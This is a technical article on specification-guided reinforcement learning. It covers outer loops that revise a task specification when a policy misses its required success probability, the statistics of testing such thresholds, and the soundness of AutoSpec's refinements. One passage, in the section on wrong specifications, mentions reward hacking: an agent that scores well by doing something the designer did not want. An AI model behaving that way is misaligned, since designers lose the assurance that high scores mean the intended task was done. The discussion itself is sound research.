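# Revising a reinforcement-learning objective when the learned policy misses its required success probability

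## Learning from a written specification

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent tries actions in an environment, receives numerical feedback and adjusts its behavior to improve that feedback. A designer usually writes the rule that produces the feedback, but in specification-guided reinforcement learning the designer describes the task in a formal language and software computes the feedback from that description. Some systems also accept a required probability of success as input. For example, a warehouse robot might have to reach a loading bay without touching a shelf in at least 95 runs out of 100.

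Trained policies often miss the required success probability. Since 2021, researchers have built several systems that respond by changing the objective and retraining, repeating this until the agent succeeds often enough or a budget runs out. The agent can therefore end up learning a different task from the one the designer wrote, and whether the difference matters depends on the kind of change the system makes.

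### Environments, policies and rewards

Researchers usually model the environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities. The transition probabilities give the chance of reaching each possible next state after taking a given action in a given state. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. For a robot in a building, the state might be its position and the action a speed and direction, and the transition probabilities would account for wheel slip.

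A policy is the learned rule by which an agent chooses its actions. One run of a policy in its environment is a rollout, and the states and actions it produces form a trajectory. The learning algorithm does not know the transition probabilities. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) explains the usual setup to newcomers. The algorithm has a simulator with two functions. "Reset" puts the environment into a random starting state, and "step" takes an action and returns the next state. The algorithm learns about the environment only by calling these functions many times.

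A reward function assigns a number to each state and action. Standard algorithms look for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward received t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t.

A specification is a formal statement of the task that every trajectory either satisfies or violates. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard way to measure a policy against a specification. Each trajectory scores 1 if it satisfies the specification and 0 if it does not, and the policy's satisfaction probability is the expected score over the trajectories it generates. The threshold p is the satisfaction probability that the designer requires.

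A four-state example from the 2025 tutorial shows that expected reward and satisfaction probability can rank policies differently. The task is to reach a target state eventually. One action from the start leads to the target half the time and to a dead end the other half, so the policy that chooses it has a satisfaction probability of 0.5. Another action leads to a waiting state, from which the agent reaches the target with a small probability ε at each step. The policy that waits has a satisfaction probability of 1. If the agent receives one point for every step spent at the target, with discount factor γ, the expected reward is γ/(2(1−γ)) for the risky policy and εγ²/((1−γ)(1−γ+γε)) for the waiting policy. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.005 these are 49.5 and about 32.8, so an algorithm that maximizes reward will choose the policy that fails half the time. For any discount factor, the same happens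 when ε is small enough.

Jothimurugan and colleagues also report, more generally, that for some tasks without a time limit, no discounted reward function is guaranteed to have the right optimal policy when the transition probabilities are unknown. This problem does not arise if the first H steps, for some fixed H, determine whether a trajectory satisfies the specification. The designer can then give a reward of 1 after step H for success and 0 for failure, and the policy that maximizes expected reward also maximizes the probability of satisfying the specification.

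### Why a yes-or-no task is hard to learn

That one-or-nothing reward matches the task but gives a learning algorithm very little information. The algorithm improves a policy by comparing rollouts that scored differently. If an untrained policy completes the task in one rollout out of 10,000, there is about a 90 percent chance that the first 1,000 rollouts all score zero, which leaves the algorithm with nothing to compare. Rewards this rare are called "sparse". Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) observe in *Do It for HER* that goals stated as logical formulas tend to produce sparse rewards by definition, and call such rewards "notoriously hard to optimize". Longer tasks make rewards even rarer, since the agent has to get every stage right before it receives any.

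Systems therefore translate the specification into a denser reward that gives partial credit. *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2020) does this by giving each yes-or-no condition a graded version. "Near point x" becomes 1 minus the distance to x, which is positive exactly when the robot is within one unit. "Outside obstacle O" becomes the distance to O. Two conditions joined by "and" get the smaller of their two values, and two joined by "or" get the larger, so the combined value is still positive exactly when the combined condition holds. A robot ten units from x now scores −9 and a robot nine units away scores −8, so the algorithm receives a higher reward for the closer robot even though neither has succeeded.

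Graded scores do not help when subtasks must be done in order. If a robot must visit q and then return to p, the right move at a given spot in the corridor depends on whether it has already been to q, and a reward computed from the current position alone cannot take that into account. SpectRL, the software that accompanies the 2020 paper, adds a small automaton that records which subtasks the robot has completed, and makes that record part of the state. Olivieri and colleagues use another remedy for sparse rewards, hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed rollout as a successful attempt to reach wherever the agent ended up.

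According to the 2025 tutorial, a designer who writes rewards by hand does two jobs at once: stating what the agent should accomplish and choosing numbers that will help it learn. With these techniques, the designer is supposed to do only the first job, by writing a specification, and leave the second to software.

### From a formula to a graph

SpectRL is also the name of the language in which the designer writes the task. Its basic ingredient is a predicate, a condition that each state either meets or does not, such as "the robot is in the top-left room". Four constructs turn predicates into specifications:

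- **achieve b**: at some point the trajectory reaches a state where predicate b holds.
- **φ ensuring b**: the trajectory satisfies φ, and b holds in every state along the way.
- **φ₁ ; φ₂**: an initial part of the trajectory satisfies φ₁ and the remainder satisfies φ₂.
- **φ₁ or φ₂**: the trajectory satisfies at least one of the two.

A navigation task from Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, uses all four. A robot starts in the bottom-left corner of a building with nine rooms. It must visit either the top-left or the bottom-right room, then go to the top-right room, and keep clear of an obstacle throughout:

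((achieve TopLeft or achieve BottomRight) ; achieve TopRight) ensuring AvoidObstacle

The same paper shows how to convert any such formula into an abstract graph, which represents the task as regions (vertices) joined by subtasks (edges), with no cycles. Each "achieve" adds an edge from a starting vertex to a region. The "or" merges the starting vertices of its two halves, so one edge runs from Start to TopLeft and another from Start to BottomRight. The semicolon joins the ends of what comes before it to the beginning of what comes after, which adds an edge from each of those rooms to TopRight. The "ensuring" attaches the obstacle condition to every edge. The finished graph has four regions and four edges.

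Each edge in the graph is a reach-avoid task, which requires reaching a target region without leaving a set of safe states. The conversion provably preserves the formula's meaning, since a trajectory satisfies the formula if and only if it follows some path through the graph from the start to a final region and stays within the safe states for every edge.

The conversion makes learning easier because each edge can have its own policy and dense reward. In the 2021 paper, that reward is the sum of a graded score for reaching the target region and a safety term, which is zero while the robot is safe and can only lower the reward when it is not. The paper's algorithm, DiRL, trains edge policies one at a time, estimates how often each succeeds, and uses a shortest-path search to find the route most likely to complete the whole task.

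The search matters because a formula doesn't describe the building's layout. In the nine-room example, the formula allows either the bottom-right or the top-left room as the first stop and gives no preference between them, but no direct route leads from the bottom-right room to the top-right one. An algorithm that settles on the bottom-right room early may never finish. Jothimurugan and colleagues tested DiRL and five other methods on two formulas of this kind. Besides DiRL, only one method learned to satisfy either formula.

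### Coarse, wrong and impossible specifications

A learner can fail even when its specification is correct, as a simpler task in a similar nine-room building shows. A robot must go from Start to a region called Mid and then to Goal. The formula is "achieve Mid ; achieve Goal", and its abstract graph is a single chain, Start → Mid → Goal. Part of Mid is a trap that the robot can never leave, but the robot can reach Goal from the rest of Mid. The example comes from *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2026), which presents a system called AutoSpec.

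When an algorithm like DiRL trains on this graph, the policy for Start → Mid earns its reward for reaching any part of Mid, including the trap. The policy for Mid → Goal then has to begin wherever the first policy leaves the robot. If that is the trap, further training will not help. The formula is logically correct, since a robot stuck in the trap never reaches Goal and its trajectory violates the specification, as the designer would want. But the robot receives full credit for the Start → Mid edge before the violation affects its score.

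Ambadkar and colleagues call a specification like this one coarse. It is logically correct, but its regions or logical structure give the algorithm too little information to build a useful reward. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, 2026), a summary of a doctoral thesis, adds that such specifications "can miss environmental complexities, such as trap states or misaligned predicates".

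By this definition, whether a formula is too coarse depends on the learning algorithm as well as the formula. The two nine-room formulas that most methods failed on in the 2021 experiments were adequate for DiRL, which plans over the graph, but too coarse for algorithms that do not. When a policy misses its required success probability, a designer can sometimes fix the problem by changing the algorithm instead of the specification.

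A specification can also be wrong, meaning that it does not express what the designer intended. Suppose the robot should carry a parcel from Mid to Goal, but the formula specifies only locations. A policy could then satisfy the formula in every rollout without ever picking up a parcel. Ambadkar's thesis summary describes how small mismatches between a designer's intent and the formal objective lead to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well by doing something the designer did not want. The satisfaction probability would not reveal the error, because it measures only agreement with the formula.

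A specification is impossible if no policy can satisfy it in the given environment. If a wall sealed Goal off completely, the Start–Mid–Goal task would be impossible however the designer drew Mid. In *Learning Minimally-Violating Continuous Control for Infeasible Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, Cai, Mann and colleagues (2022) leave the formula for such a task unchanged and train the robot to violate it as little as possible. In a milder form of impossibility, some policies reach Goal but none reaches it with at least the required probability p, perhaps because the floor is slippery.

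A coarse task and an impossible one can both produce a low success rate, so the rate alone does not show whether a better specification would help. If the specification is wrong, the success rate may not be low, and a system that reacts only to low rates would not revise it.

### The outer loop

The systems that revise their objective share a procedure, the outer loop, which runs around an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, the base learner. It has four steps:

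1. **Train.** The base learner learns a policy for the current objective.
2. **Measure.** The loop runs the policy many times and estimates its satisfaction probability from the share of rollouts that succeed. If the estimate meets the threshold p, the loop stops.
3. **Revise.** The loop uses evidence from the rollouts to change the objective.
4. **Retrain.** The base learner learns again under the revised objective, and the loop returns to measuring.

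In the trap example, the loop would detect that the robot rarely gets from Mid to Goal, redraw Mid based on where the failed attempts began, and train again.

Revision here means any change to the objective between rounds of learning. A revision is a refinement if every trajectory that satisfies the new specification also satisfies the original. It is a relaxation if the new specification accepts trajectories that the original rejected. Some revisions are neither, such as a change to the reward alone. All of them weaken the separation described earlier between stating the task and helping the learner, because the objective is again used for both. Only a property such as refinement then guarantees that success on the new task still counts as success on the old one.

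*Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) describes an early version of the loop. An agent had to cross a labyrinth, parts of which contained lava, with a success probability of at least 0.95. A separate policy handled each stretch of the route. Each round kept the regions fixed and changed the success probability required of each stretch, which could also change the route. The paper calls this "iterative specification refinement", a looser use of the term, since the loop revised numerical requirements rather than the set of trajectories that count as success on each stretch.

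Ambadkar (2024) first presented *AutoSpec*, then a student project, as a poster at PLDI, a programming-languages conference. The abstract described the experiments as initial and the method as "CEGAR-inspired". CEGAR, or counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, checks software and hardware using a simplified model. When the check finds an apparent error that the real system cannot produce, CEGAR uses it to add detail where the model was too crude. AutoSpec uses failed rollouts in a similar way. The full paper, by Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The method works with base learners that accept SpectRL. It changes the regions and edges of the abstract graph, aiming to make every revision a refinement. It handles only tasks that a finite trajectory can complete. Other systems have a language model rewrite the reward code directly, without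 a logical formula to constrain the revisions.

Revising the specification is still unusual. In a 2026 review of the field, Guo and colleagues found that most methods still learn a policy for one fixed specification, and that researchers typically test their methods in isolated environments with little task variety. Their benchmark provides 19 shared environment variants, but it tests how well a policy handles new specifications, which is a separate problem from repairing a specification that has failed. Neary and colleagues ran their loop in labyrinths, while Ambadkar and colleagues used grids of rooms and a simulated robot arm, so the success rates in the two papers are not directly comparable.

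## Measuring whether a policy meets its threshold

The outer loop estimates a policy's satisfaction probability as s/k, where s is the number of successes in k rollouts. By chance, this estimate can fall on the wrong side of the threshold p. The loop then either stops before the policy meets the threshold or revises a specification that needed no repair.

Suppose the threshold is 0.99 and a policy succeeds in 991 of 1,000 rollouts. The estimated success rate of 0.991 is above the threshold, but a policy with a true rate of 0.985 would do at least this well about 7 percent of the time. The loops of Ambadkar and colleagues and of Neary and colleagues both compare the estimate directly with the threshold, so either would accept this result.

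### How uncertain the estimate is

A confidence interval is a range around the estimate, calculated to contain the true probability in at least a chosen share of repeated experiments, usually 95 percent. The calculation treats each rollout as an independent trial with the same chance of success, so the policy must stay fixed while the rollouts run.

Hoeffding (1963), in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*, derived a simple bound. For k rollouts with true success probability q and observed share q̂,

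Pr(|q̂ − q| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2kε²).

Setting the right-hand side to an allowed error δ and solving for ε gives a half-width of √(ln(2/δ)/(2k)). With δ = 0.05 this is about 0.08 for 300 rollouts and 0.04 for 1,000. Halving the width takes four times as many rollouts.

That is too wide to check a threshold of 0.99. Even 1,000 successes in 1,000 rollouts would give a lower limit of only about 0.96. The formula makes the interval wider than necessary here because it uses the same width for every true probability, although results vary much less when a policy nearly always succeeds than when it succeeds half the time.

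An exact binomial bound uses the probabilities of the possible counts directly. It goes back to Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*. The one-sided 95 percent lower limit is the value of q at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have a probability of exactly 5 percent:

Σ (from i = s to k) C(k, i)·qⁱ·(1 − q)^(k−i) = 0.05.

If every rollout succeeds, the left-hand side is q^k. Supporting "at least 0.99" then requires 0.99^k to be at most 0.05, which takes at least 299 rollouts. One failure raises the requirement to 473 rollouts, and two raise it to 628. The one-sided Hoeffding inequality would require 14,979 rollouts without a failure to support the same statement.

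For the policy with 991 successes in 1,000 rollouts, the exact one-sided lower limit is about 0.984, so the data don't support the claim that it meets the threshold. At least 996 of the 1,000 rollouts would have to succeed to support that claim.

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues compared methods for estimating probabilities like these from simulations in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024). For a 95 percent interval with a half-width of 0.01, Hoeffding's formula needs 18,445 runs, while the exact interval needs at most 9,701. They recommend the exact interval and warn against the textbook one, which is about q̂ ± 1.96·√(q̂(1 − q̂)/k). After 300 successes in 300 rollouts, the textbook interval has zero width, as if the policy could never fail. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) describes a trade-off in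 using the exact interval. Its coverage never falls below the stated confidence but often exceeds it, which makes the interval wider than necessary.

Budde and colleagues also show how to turn an interval into a test with three answers. The policy passes if the whole interval lies above the threshold and fails if the whole interval lies below it; otherwise the answer is "unknown". In the example, the two-sided exact interval for 991 successes in 1,000 rollouts is about 0.983 to 0.996, so the answer is "unknown", and the sensible response is to collect more rollouts before changing the specification.

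### A threshold for each edge or for the whole task

In an abstract graph, "the policy meets its threshold" can refer to one edge or to the whole task. AutoSpec applies the threshold p to each edge. If each of a path's four edges succeeds with probability 0.99, the whole path succeeds with probability 0.99⁴, or about 0.96. Reaching 0.99 for the whole task requires about 0.9975 on each edge, which reduces each edge's allowed failure rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 400.

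Checking such a high rate takes many rollouts. One way to get 95 percent confidence in all four edges together is to allow each a 1.25 percent chance of error. Each edge then needs about 1,750 successes without a failure, or about 7,000 rollouts in total. The loop can instead run the four policies one after another from the original start and count completed tasks. These rollouts are longer, but 299 successes without a failure are enough to support 0.99 for the whole task with the same confidence.

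Edge measurements still show which edge needs work. A loop can use them to choose a revision, then use complete runs to decide whether to stop.

### Where each edge starts

Multiplying edge success rates is also a problem because an edge's success can depend on where the previous edge left the robot, as with the trap in Mid. More rollouts will not fix this.

In the Start–Mid–Goal task, suppose the trap covers 10 percent of Mid and the second policy always reaches Goal from the rest of Mid. If a tester starts the second policy from random points in Mid, it succeeds 90 percent of the time. Suppose also that the first policy always reaches Mid but ends in the trap in 40 percent of its rollouts. Multiplying the two average success rates gives 100% × 90% = 90%, but the robot reaches Goal only 60 percent of the time. If the first policy always avoided the trap, the robot would reach Goal every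 time, and the product would still be 90 percent.

The product is correct if the tester starts each edge from the states where successful runs of the earlier edges end, in the same proportions. Each factor is then the chance of completing one more edge given that the robot has completed the previous ones. But the proportions of these end states change whenever the loop retrains an earlier policy, so a success rate measured for Mid → Goal may no longer apply after a change to Start → Mid, even if the Mid → Goal policy is unchanged.

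Neary and colleagues avoid this dependence by using the worst case. Each subtask must succeed with at least its required probability from every state in which it may begin, and every state in which one subtask can successfully end must be an allowed start for the next. Under these conditions, they prove that the whole-task probability is at least the value calculated from the subtask requirements. In a simple chain, the first policy succeeds with probability at least p₁, and the second succeeds with probability at least p₂ from wherever the first successfully finishes. The chance of completing both is therefore at least p₁p₂. The same step extends the bound to longer chains.

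The bound can be very pessimistic. In the trap example, the worst-case success rate from Mid is zero even if the robot almost never enters the trap. The worst case is also hard to measure. Neary and colleagues estimated it from 300 rollouts with randomly sampled starting states, which gives the average success rate. They acknowledged that this was only a rough estimate of the lower bound. If one starting state in a thousand always led to failure, 300 random starts would miss all such states about 74 percent of the time. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the pooled rollouts would not help, because it would bound only the average.

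A tester can check each starting state separately if there are only a few. For 20 states, with a 5 percent error split equally among them, the tester needs 597 successes in a row from each state, or nearly 12,000 rollouts in total. This is impossible with infinitely many starting states, as in a continuous space, so a guarantee there also needs an argument that nearby states have similar success rates.

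The satisfaction probability for the task as a whole is an average over starting states, so a policy can meet a threshold of 0.99 and still fail every time from 1 percent of them. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) similarly defines performance as an average over real-world environments. A designer who needs reliable behavior from every starting state or in every building has to include that requirement when specifying the threshold.

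### Keeping the first revision that passes

The calculations so far apply to one policy tested once, but an outer loop produces many policies and stops when one passes. AutoSpec tries up to four kinds of revision on a failing edge, in a fixed order, and keeps the first whose estimated success rate exceeds p.

Suppose all four revisions lead to policies with a true success rate of 0.985, and passing requires more than 990 successes in 1,000 rollouts. Each policy has about a 7 percent chance of passing. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.93⁴, or about 25 percent. If the loop tests four such policies on each of five edges, it has up to 20 chances to accept an inadequate policy, and the probability of at least one false acceptance is about 76 percent. The recorded scores won't reveal these errors, because every accepted policy has a score of at least 0.991.

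These figures describe policies just below the threshold. A policy with a true success rate of 0.9 would almost never pass. Ambadkar and colleagues chose 0.99 as a difficult target to make improvements visible, so a near miss matters less in their experiments than it would in a system intended for deployment.

Testing one policy repeatedly causes a similar error. A tester might run 100 rollouts, see a disappointing result, run 100 more, and stop as soon as the estimate looks good. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) finds this mistake in most earlier work on its problem, where an algorithm keeps sampling until its interval is narrow enough. The paper also proves that, for some true probabilities, standard intervals, including Hoeffding's and the exact interval, are certain to exclude the true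 value at some point if checking continues without limit. *AnyRank* (2026) reports the same problem in robotics and adds that hardware tests are often too small for the large-sample approximations common in the field.

### Confirming with fresh rollouts

The simplest remedy is to choose the policy using one set of rollouts and test it with a new set, with the number of new rollouts and the pass mark fixed beforehand. Because the new rollouts had no part in the choice, their success rate is an unbiased estimate of the policy's success probability.

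In the four-revision example, a second test with the same pass mark would reduce the chance of a false acceptance from about 25 percent to under 2 percent. Requiring 996 successes in the second test would reduce it much further, since a policy with a true rate of 0.985 reaches that mark in fewer than one in 1,000 tests. But a policy with a true rate of 0.995, which comfortably meets the threshold, would fail the stricter test more than half the time. Reducing both false acceptances and false rejections requires more rollouts.

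Confirmation also stops protecting against false passes if each failure leads to another revision and another attempt. After enough rounds, some inadequate policy will pass both tests.

### Dividing the allowed error among tests

If the loop may run several confirmation tests, it can divide the allowed error probability among them. By the union bound, the chance that at least one test makes an error is at most the sum of their individual error chances. With four tests and a total allowed error of 5 percent, each test gets 1.25 percent, and the number of consecutive successful rollouts needed to support a success probability of at least 0.99 grows from 299 to 437.

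If the number of tests isn't known in advance, the allowances can shrink so that their sum never exceeds the total, δ. Kueffner and colleagues analyze this for repeated checks of a growing sample, but adding the allowances works equally well for a series of new policies if each gets fresh rollouts. The allowance can start at δ/2 and halve with each test, or it can be 6δ/(π²i²) for test number i. Both schedules add up to δ. The tenth test requires 988 successes without a failure under halving and 806 under the slower schedule. For repeated checks of one sample, Kueffner and colleagues show that slower schedules eventually give narrower intervals, and that with halving and evenly spaced checks the guaranteed width never shrinks to zero.

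### Stopping a test early

Fixing the number of rollouts in advance wastes rollouts when the answer becomes clear early. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, developed a test that checks the evidence after every observation and stops when it is strong enough. The designer chooses a rate p₀ slightly above the threshold and a rate p₁ slightly below it. The test limits the chance of rejecting a policy at p₀ or better to about α, and the chance of accepting one at p₁ or worse to about β. Either answer is acceptable for a policy between the two rates, a range called the "indifference region".

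After s successes and f failures, the test calculates how much better the lower rate explains the results than the higher one:

L = (p₁/p₀)^s · ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))^f.

The test accepts the policy when L falls to β/(1 − α), rejects it when L rises to (1 − β)/α, and otherwise runs another rollout. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) is a good short introduction, although its printed rule swaps acceptance and rejection. It also reports a simulation with 10,000 repetitions in which the requested error rates were 0.2 and 0.1 and the actual rates were about 0.175 and 0.082.

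For a threshold of 0.99, with p₀ = 0.995, p₁ = 0.985 and α = β = 0.05, each success multiplies L by about 0.99 and each failure multiplies it by 3. The test accepts the policy after 292 successes if there are no failures, and each failure raises that number by about 109. It rejects the policy if three of the first 37 rollouts fail. On average, the test takes roughly 600 rollouts for a policy at 0.995 and between 400 and 500 for one at 0.985. A fixed-size test with the same error limits needs about 1,050. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no test with equally small error rates needs fewer observations on average when the true success rate is p₀ or p₁.

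Wald's test corrects for repeated checks of one policy, but not for testing several policies. If the loop may test four revisions, it still has to divide β by four. A policy that never fails then needs 429 successes to be accepted, up from 292.

### Intervals that remain valid at any stopping time

Wald's test gives a decision but no range for the true success probability. A confidence sequence gives a new interval for that probability after every rollout. An ordinary 95 percent interval has a 95 percent chance of containing the true probability at a sample size chosen in advance. With a 95 percent confidence sequence, there is a 95 percent chance that every interval contains it, so the tester can stop at any time and for any reason, including a good-looking result.

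Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give several constructions. Scaled to outcomes of 0 and 1, their simplest formula has a half-width after k rollouts of

0.85·√((ln ln(2k) + 0.72·ln(10.4/δ))/k).

For 1,000 rollouts and δ = 0.05, this interval has a half-width of about 0.065, compared with 0.043 for Hoeffding's fixed-size interval. Howard and colleagues found that a more carefully tuned version was at most twice as wide as the usual fixed-size interval across sample sizes spanning five orders of magnitude.

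Like Hoeffding's interval, the simple formula gives intervals that are too wide for thresholds near 1. Kueffner and colleagues construct a confidence sequence analogous to the exact binomial interval. Before each rollout, the method predicts the chance of success from the earlier results. It permanently discards any fixed success rate q once the predictions have assigned the observed results more than 1/δ times the probability that q assigns them. The chance that it ever discards the true rate is at most δ.

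The number of rollouts needed depends on the initial prediction. If the method initially treats all success rates as equally plausible, it needs 984 consecutive successes to rule out every rate up to 0.99 at δ = 0.05. Starting with a prediction concentrated near 0.99 (a Beta distribution with parameters 100 and 1) reduces this to 472. The fixed-size test needs 299, but the tester must choose that number in advance and not change it.

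An outer loop can give each new policy its own confidence sequence and its own share of the error allowance δ, then keep running rollouts while the interval contains p. If the rollout budget runs out first, the result is still "unknown" rather than a success or a failure.

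## Making the specification stricter so that it is easier to learn

When a policy misses its threshold, AutoSpec makes the task stricter. This can help by keeping the learner away from choices that earn full credit early but ruin the rest of the run, such as stopping in the trap in Mid.

### What refinement guarantees

By definition, every trajectory that satisfies a refinement φᵣ also satisfies the original specification φ. For any policy π, this gives

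Pr_π(φᵣ) ≤ Pr_π(φ).

A policy that satisfies the refinement with probability at least p also satisfies the original specification with at least that probability, so a lower confidence limit calculated from successes on the refined task is also valid for the original. But a policy can miss the threshold on the refined task and still meet it on the original, so a designer should score the final policy against the original formula too.

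Since the inequality holds for every policy, including the best one, refinement can never raise the highest achievable success probability. It can help only if the learner was not finding the best policy. Suppose a robot can reach its target through a narrow passage or by a long detour. A perfect controller would succeed 99 percent of the time through the passage and 95 percent by the detour, but the learner has settled on the passage and succeeds only 60 percent of the time. A refinement that forbids the passage lowers the best achievable rate from 99 to 95 percent. If the learner then succeeds 93 percent of the time by the detour, its policy is much better than before. But if the required success probability is 97 percent, no policy can meet it on the refined task, although one could have on the original.

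The definition doesn't require a refinement to be useful or even possible to satisfy. A specification that no trajectory satisfies refines every other specification. Ambadkar and colleagues use "soundness" to mean the guarantee that a revision is a refinement. This doesn't guarantee that the revision helps, which can only be determined by training.

### How this differs from reward shaping

Reward shaping is an older way to help a learner. It adds extra rewards along the way and leaves the task itself alone. In the best-known version, the designer chooses a potential function Φ that gives each state a number for how promising it looks. A step from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

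F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced this form and traced some well-known bugs in reward shaping to extra rewards that do not have it.

Over a run of T steps, the discounted extra rewards cancel in pairs and leave γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If Φ is zero wherever a run can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That amount depends only on the starting state, so shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress the condition on final states, which also applies when a time limit cuts a run short. Q-values are a learner's estimates of the total future reward from each action. Wiewiora (2011) proved that a learner that receives the extra rewards makes the same updates as one that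 receives none but starts with Q-values based on Φ.

For the same reason, shaping the reward for the Start → Mid edge cannot keep the robot out of the trap. An attempt at that edge ends when the robot arrives anywhere in Mid, so Φ must be zero throughout Mid, including the trap. Arriving in the trap therefore still earns the same reward as arriving elsewhere in Mid. Müller and Kudenko point out that an incentive to finish in the right place has to come from the original reward.

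Refinement does change that incentive. If the new target is Mid without the trap, arriving in the trap earns no credit, and a policy that was optimal for the old edge may no longer be optimal. The designer therefore loses the guarantee that the best policies stay the same and keeps only the one-sided inequality. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) separates additive shaping from methods that replace the reward. AutoSpec is closer to replacement, because it recomputes an edge's reward from a different region.

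Neither guarantee ensures faster learning. Müller and Kudenko gave a learner on a 25-by-25 grid the ideal potential, which is the true long-run value of every state. It learned the route quickly when its initial Q-values were zero, but when they were 1 or −1 it had not converged after 100,000 training steps. A sound refinement can fail to speed up learning in the same way.

### AutoSpec's sequence of attempts

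AutoSpec takes an environment, a SpectRL formula, a threshold p and a base learner. Ambadkar and colleagues give the procedure in pseudocode, which amounts to five steps:

1. Convert the formula to an abstract graph G and run the base learner on it to obtain edge policies.
2. Take an edge e = u → u′. Skip it if the base learner produced no policy for it or if its policy already meets p.
3. Otherwise, run the edge's policy and record a batch of rollouts.
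4. Try four operations in a fixed order: SeqRefine, AddRefine, PastRefine and OrRefine. After each one, train a policy for the revised edge and estimate its success rate. Keep the first revision that scores above p.
5. Run the base learner again on the updated graph and move on to the next edge.

AutoSpec tries small changes before large ones. SeqRefine only redraws existing regions, while OrRefine adds new connections to the graph. AutoSpec does not first diagnose why an edge failed, so it may train policies for two or three unsuitable revisions before it reaches the right one.

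AutoSpec starts each attempt from the same graph and the same rollouts, so it never combines two operations on one edge. If an edge has two problems and each operation fixes only one of them, each revision may fail on its own. The pseudocode also rejects revisions that help but fall short of p. When p is 0.99, for example, it rejects a revision that raises an edge's success probability from 0.20 to 0.90.

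DiRL trains an edge only when its route search needs it, so an edge may have no policy because the search finished without it. An edge also has no policy if the robot never reached the region where it begins. In that case, AutoSpec has no rollouts to learn from and must first repair an earlier edge. For example, if Start → Mid always fails, AutoSpec must repair it and rerun the base learner before Mid → Goal gets a policy and can be revised. This works only if the loop visits Start → Mid first. The pseudocode goes through the edges once, in no specified order, although the accompanying text describes a process that repeats until the policy is satisfactory.

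AutoSpec does try to revise the edge of a learned policy that never succeeds. But three of the operations build new regions from successful rollouts, so they have little data to use in this case.

### What a soundness proof has to show

Ambadkar and colleagues state a theorem that all four operations produce refinements. Checking it requires the exact condition for satisfying an abstract graph, which Jothimurugan and colleagues defined in their 2021 paper. Let β(u) be the region attached to vertex u and β(e) the set of safe states attached to edge e. A trajectory satisfies the graph if someone can choose a path from the start vertex to a final vertex, and a time step for each vertex on the path, such that:

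- the time steps are in order;
- at each chosen step, the trajectory is inside the region of the corresponding vertex;
- between two chosen steps, the trajectory stays within the safe states of the edge that joins those vertices.

A schedule is a path together with its time steps. An operation is sound if every schedule that works for the revised graph can be turned into one that works for the old graph. Refinement carries over from round to round, so if the second revision refines the first and the first refines the original, the second also refines the original. After one unsound operation, later revisions would no longer be guaranteed to refine the original.

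### SeqRefine: redrawing the target and the safe states

SeqRefine makes two changes at once. The first, ReachRefine, shrinks the edge's target region to the part that the robot has actually reached:

b_r = b ∩ ConvexHull(S_r).

Here b is the old target region β(u′), and S_r is the set of states inside b that appear in the recorded rollouts. The convex hull of S_r is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains those states. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

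ReachRefine helps when part of the target lies behind a wall. A graded reward based on distance can pull the robot toward the wall because the unreachable part is close by. Once ReachRefine removes that part, the reward guides the robot toward the part it can enter.

The second change, AvoidRefine, removes states from the safe set c = β(e):

c_r = c \ ConvexHull(O_r).

The backslash means "without", and O_r contains the last k states of every rollout that ended by leaving the safe set. The designer chooses k. If the robot often hits a wall near a narrow door, AvoidRefine marks the approach to that door as unsafe, so training the next policy favors another route.

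The soundness proof for SeqRefine is short and correct. The graph keeps the same vertices and edges, b_r is contained in b, and c_r is contained in c, so any schedule that works with the smaller regions also works with the larger ones.

This argument does not depend on the quality of the data. The recorded states might come from a bad policy, from only five rollouts or from a faulty position sensor. For any hull, its intersection with b lies inside b, and removing the hull from c leaves a subset of c. If no rollout reached the target, the hull and the new target are both empty, so the revised task is impossible but still a refinement.

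Poor data can also make the revision useless in less obvious ways. Suppose Mid were a stretch of corridor, so that each arrival is a point on a line. After n recorded arrivals, the chance that the next arrival from the same policy falls outside their range is 2/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 arrivals is equally likely to be the leftmost or the rightmost. With 20 arrivals, that chance is almost 10 percent. It takes 199 arrivals to reduce it to 1 percent, which is still the entire failure rate that a threshold of 0.99 allows. The chance of falling outside the recorded region is larger in two dimensions, at about 1.8 percent for 1,000 arrivals spread evenly over a square room. Retraining can reduce these losses somewhat by steering the robot toward the middle of the new region.

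A hull can also cover too much. If some rollouts hit the left post of a doorway and others hit the right post, the hull around the failures spans the opening, and AvoidRefine marks the doorway as unsafe. If there is no other way through, the revised edge scores zero and AutoSpec discards the revision. The intersection keeps a revision sound, but the test in step 4 is needed to reject one that doesn't help.

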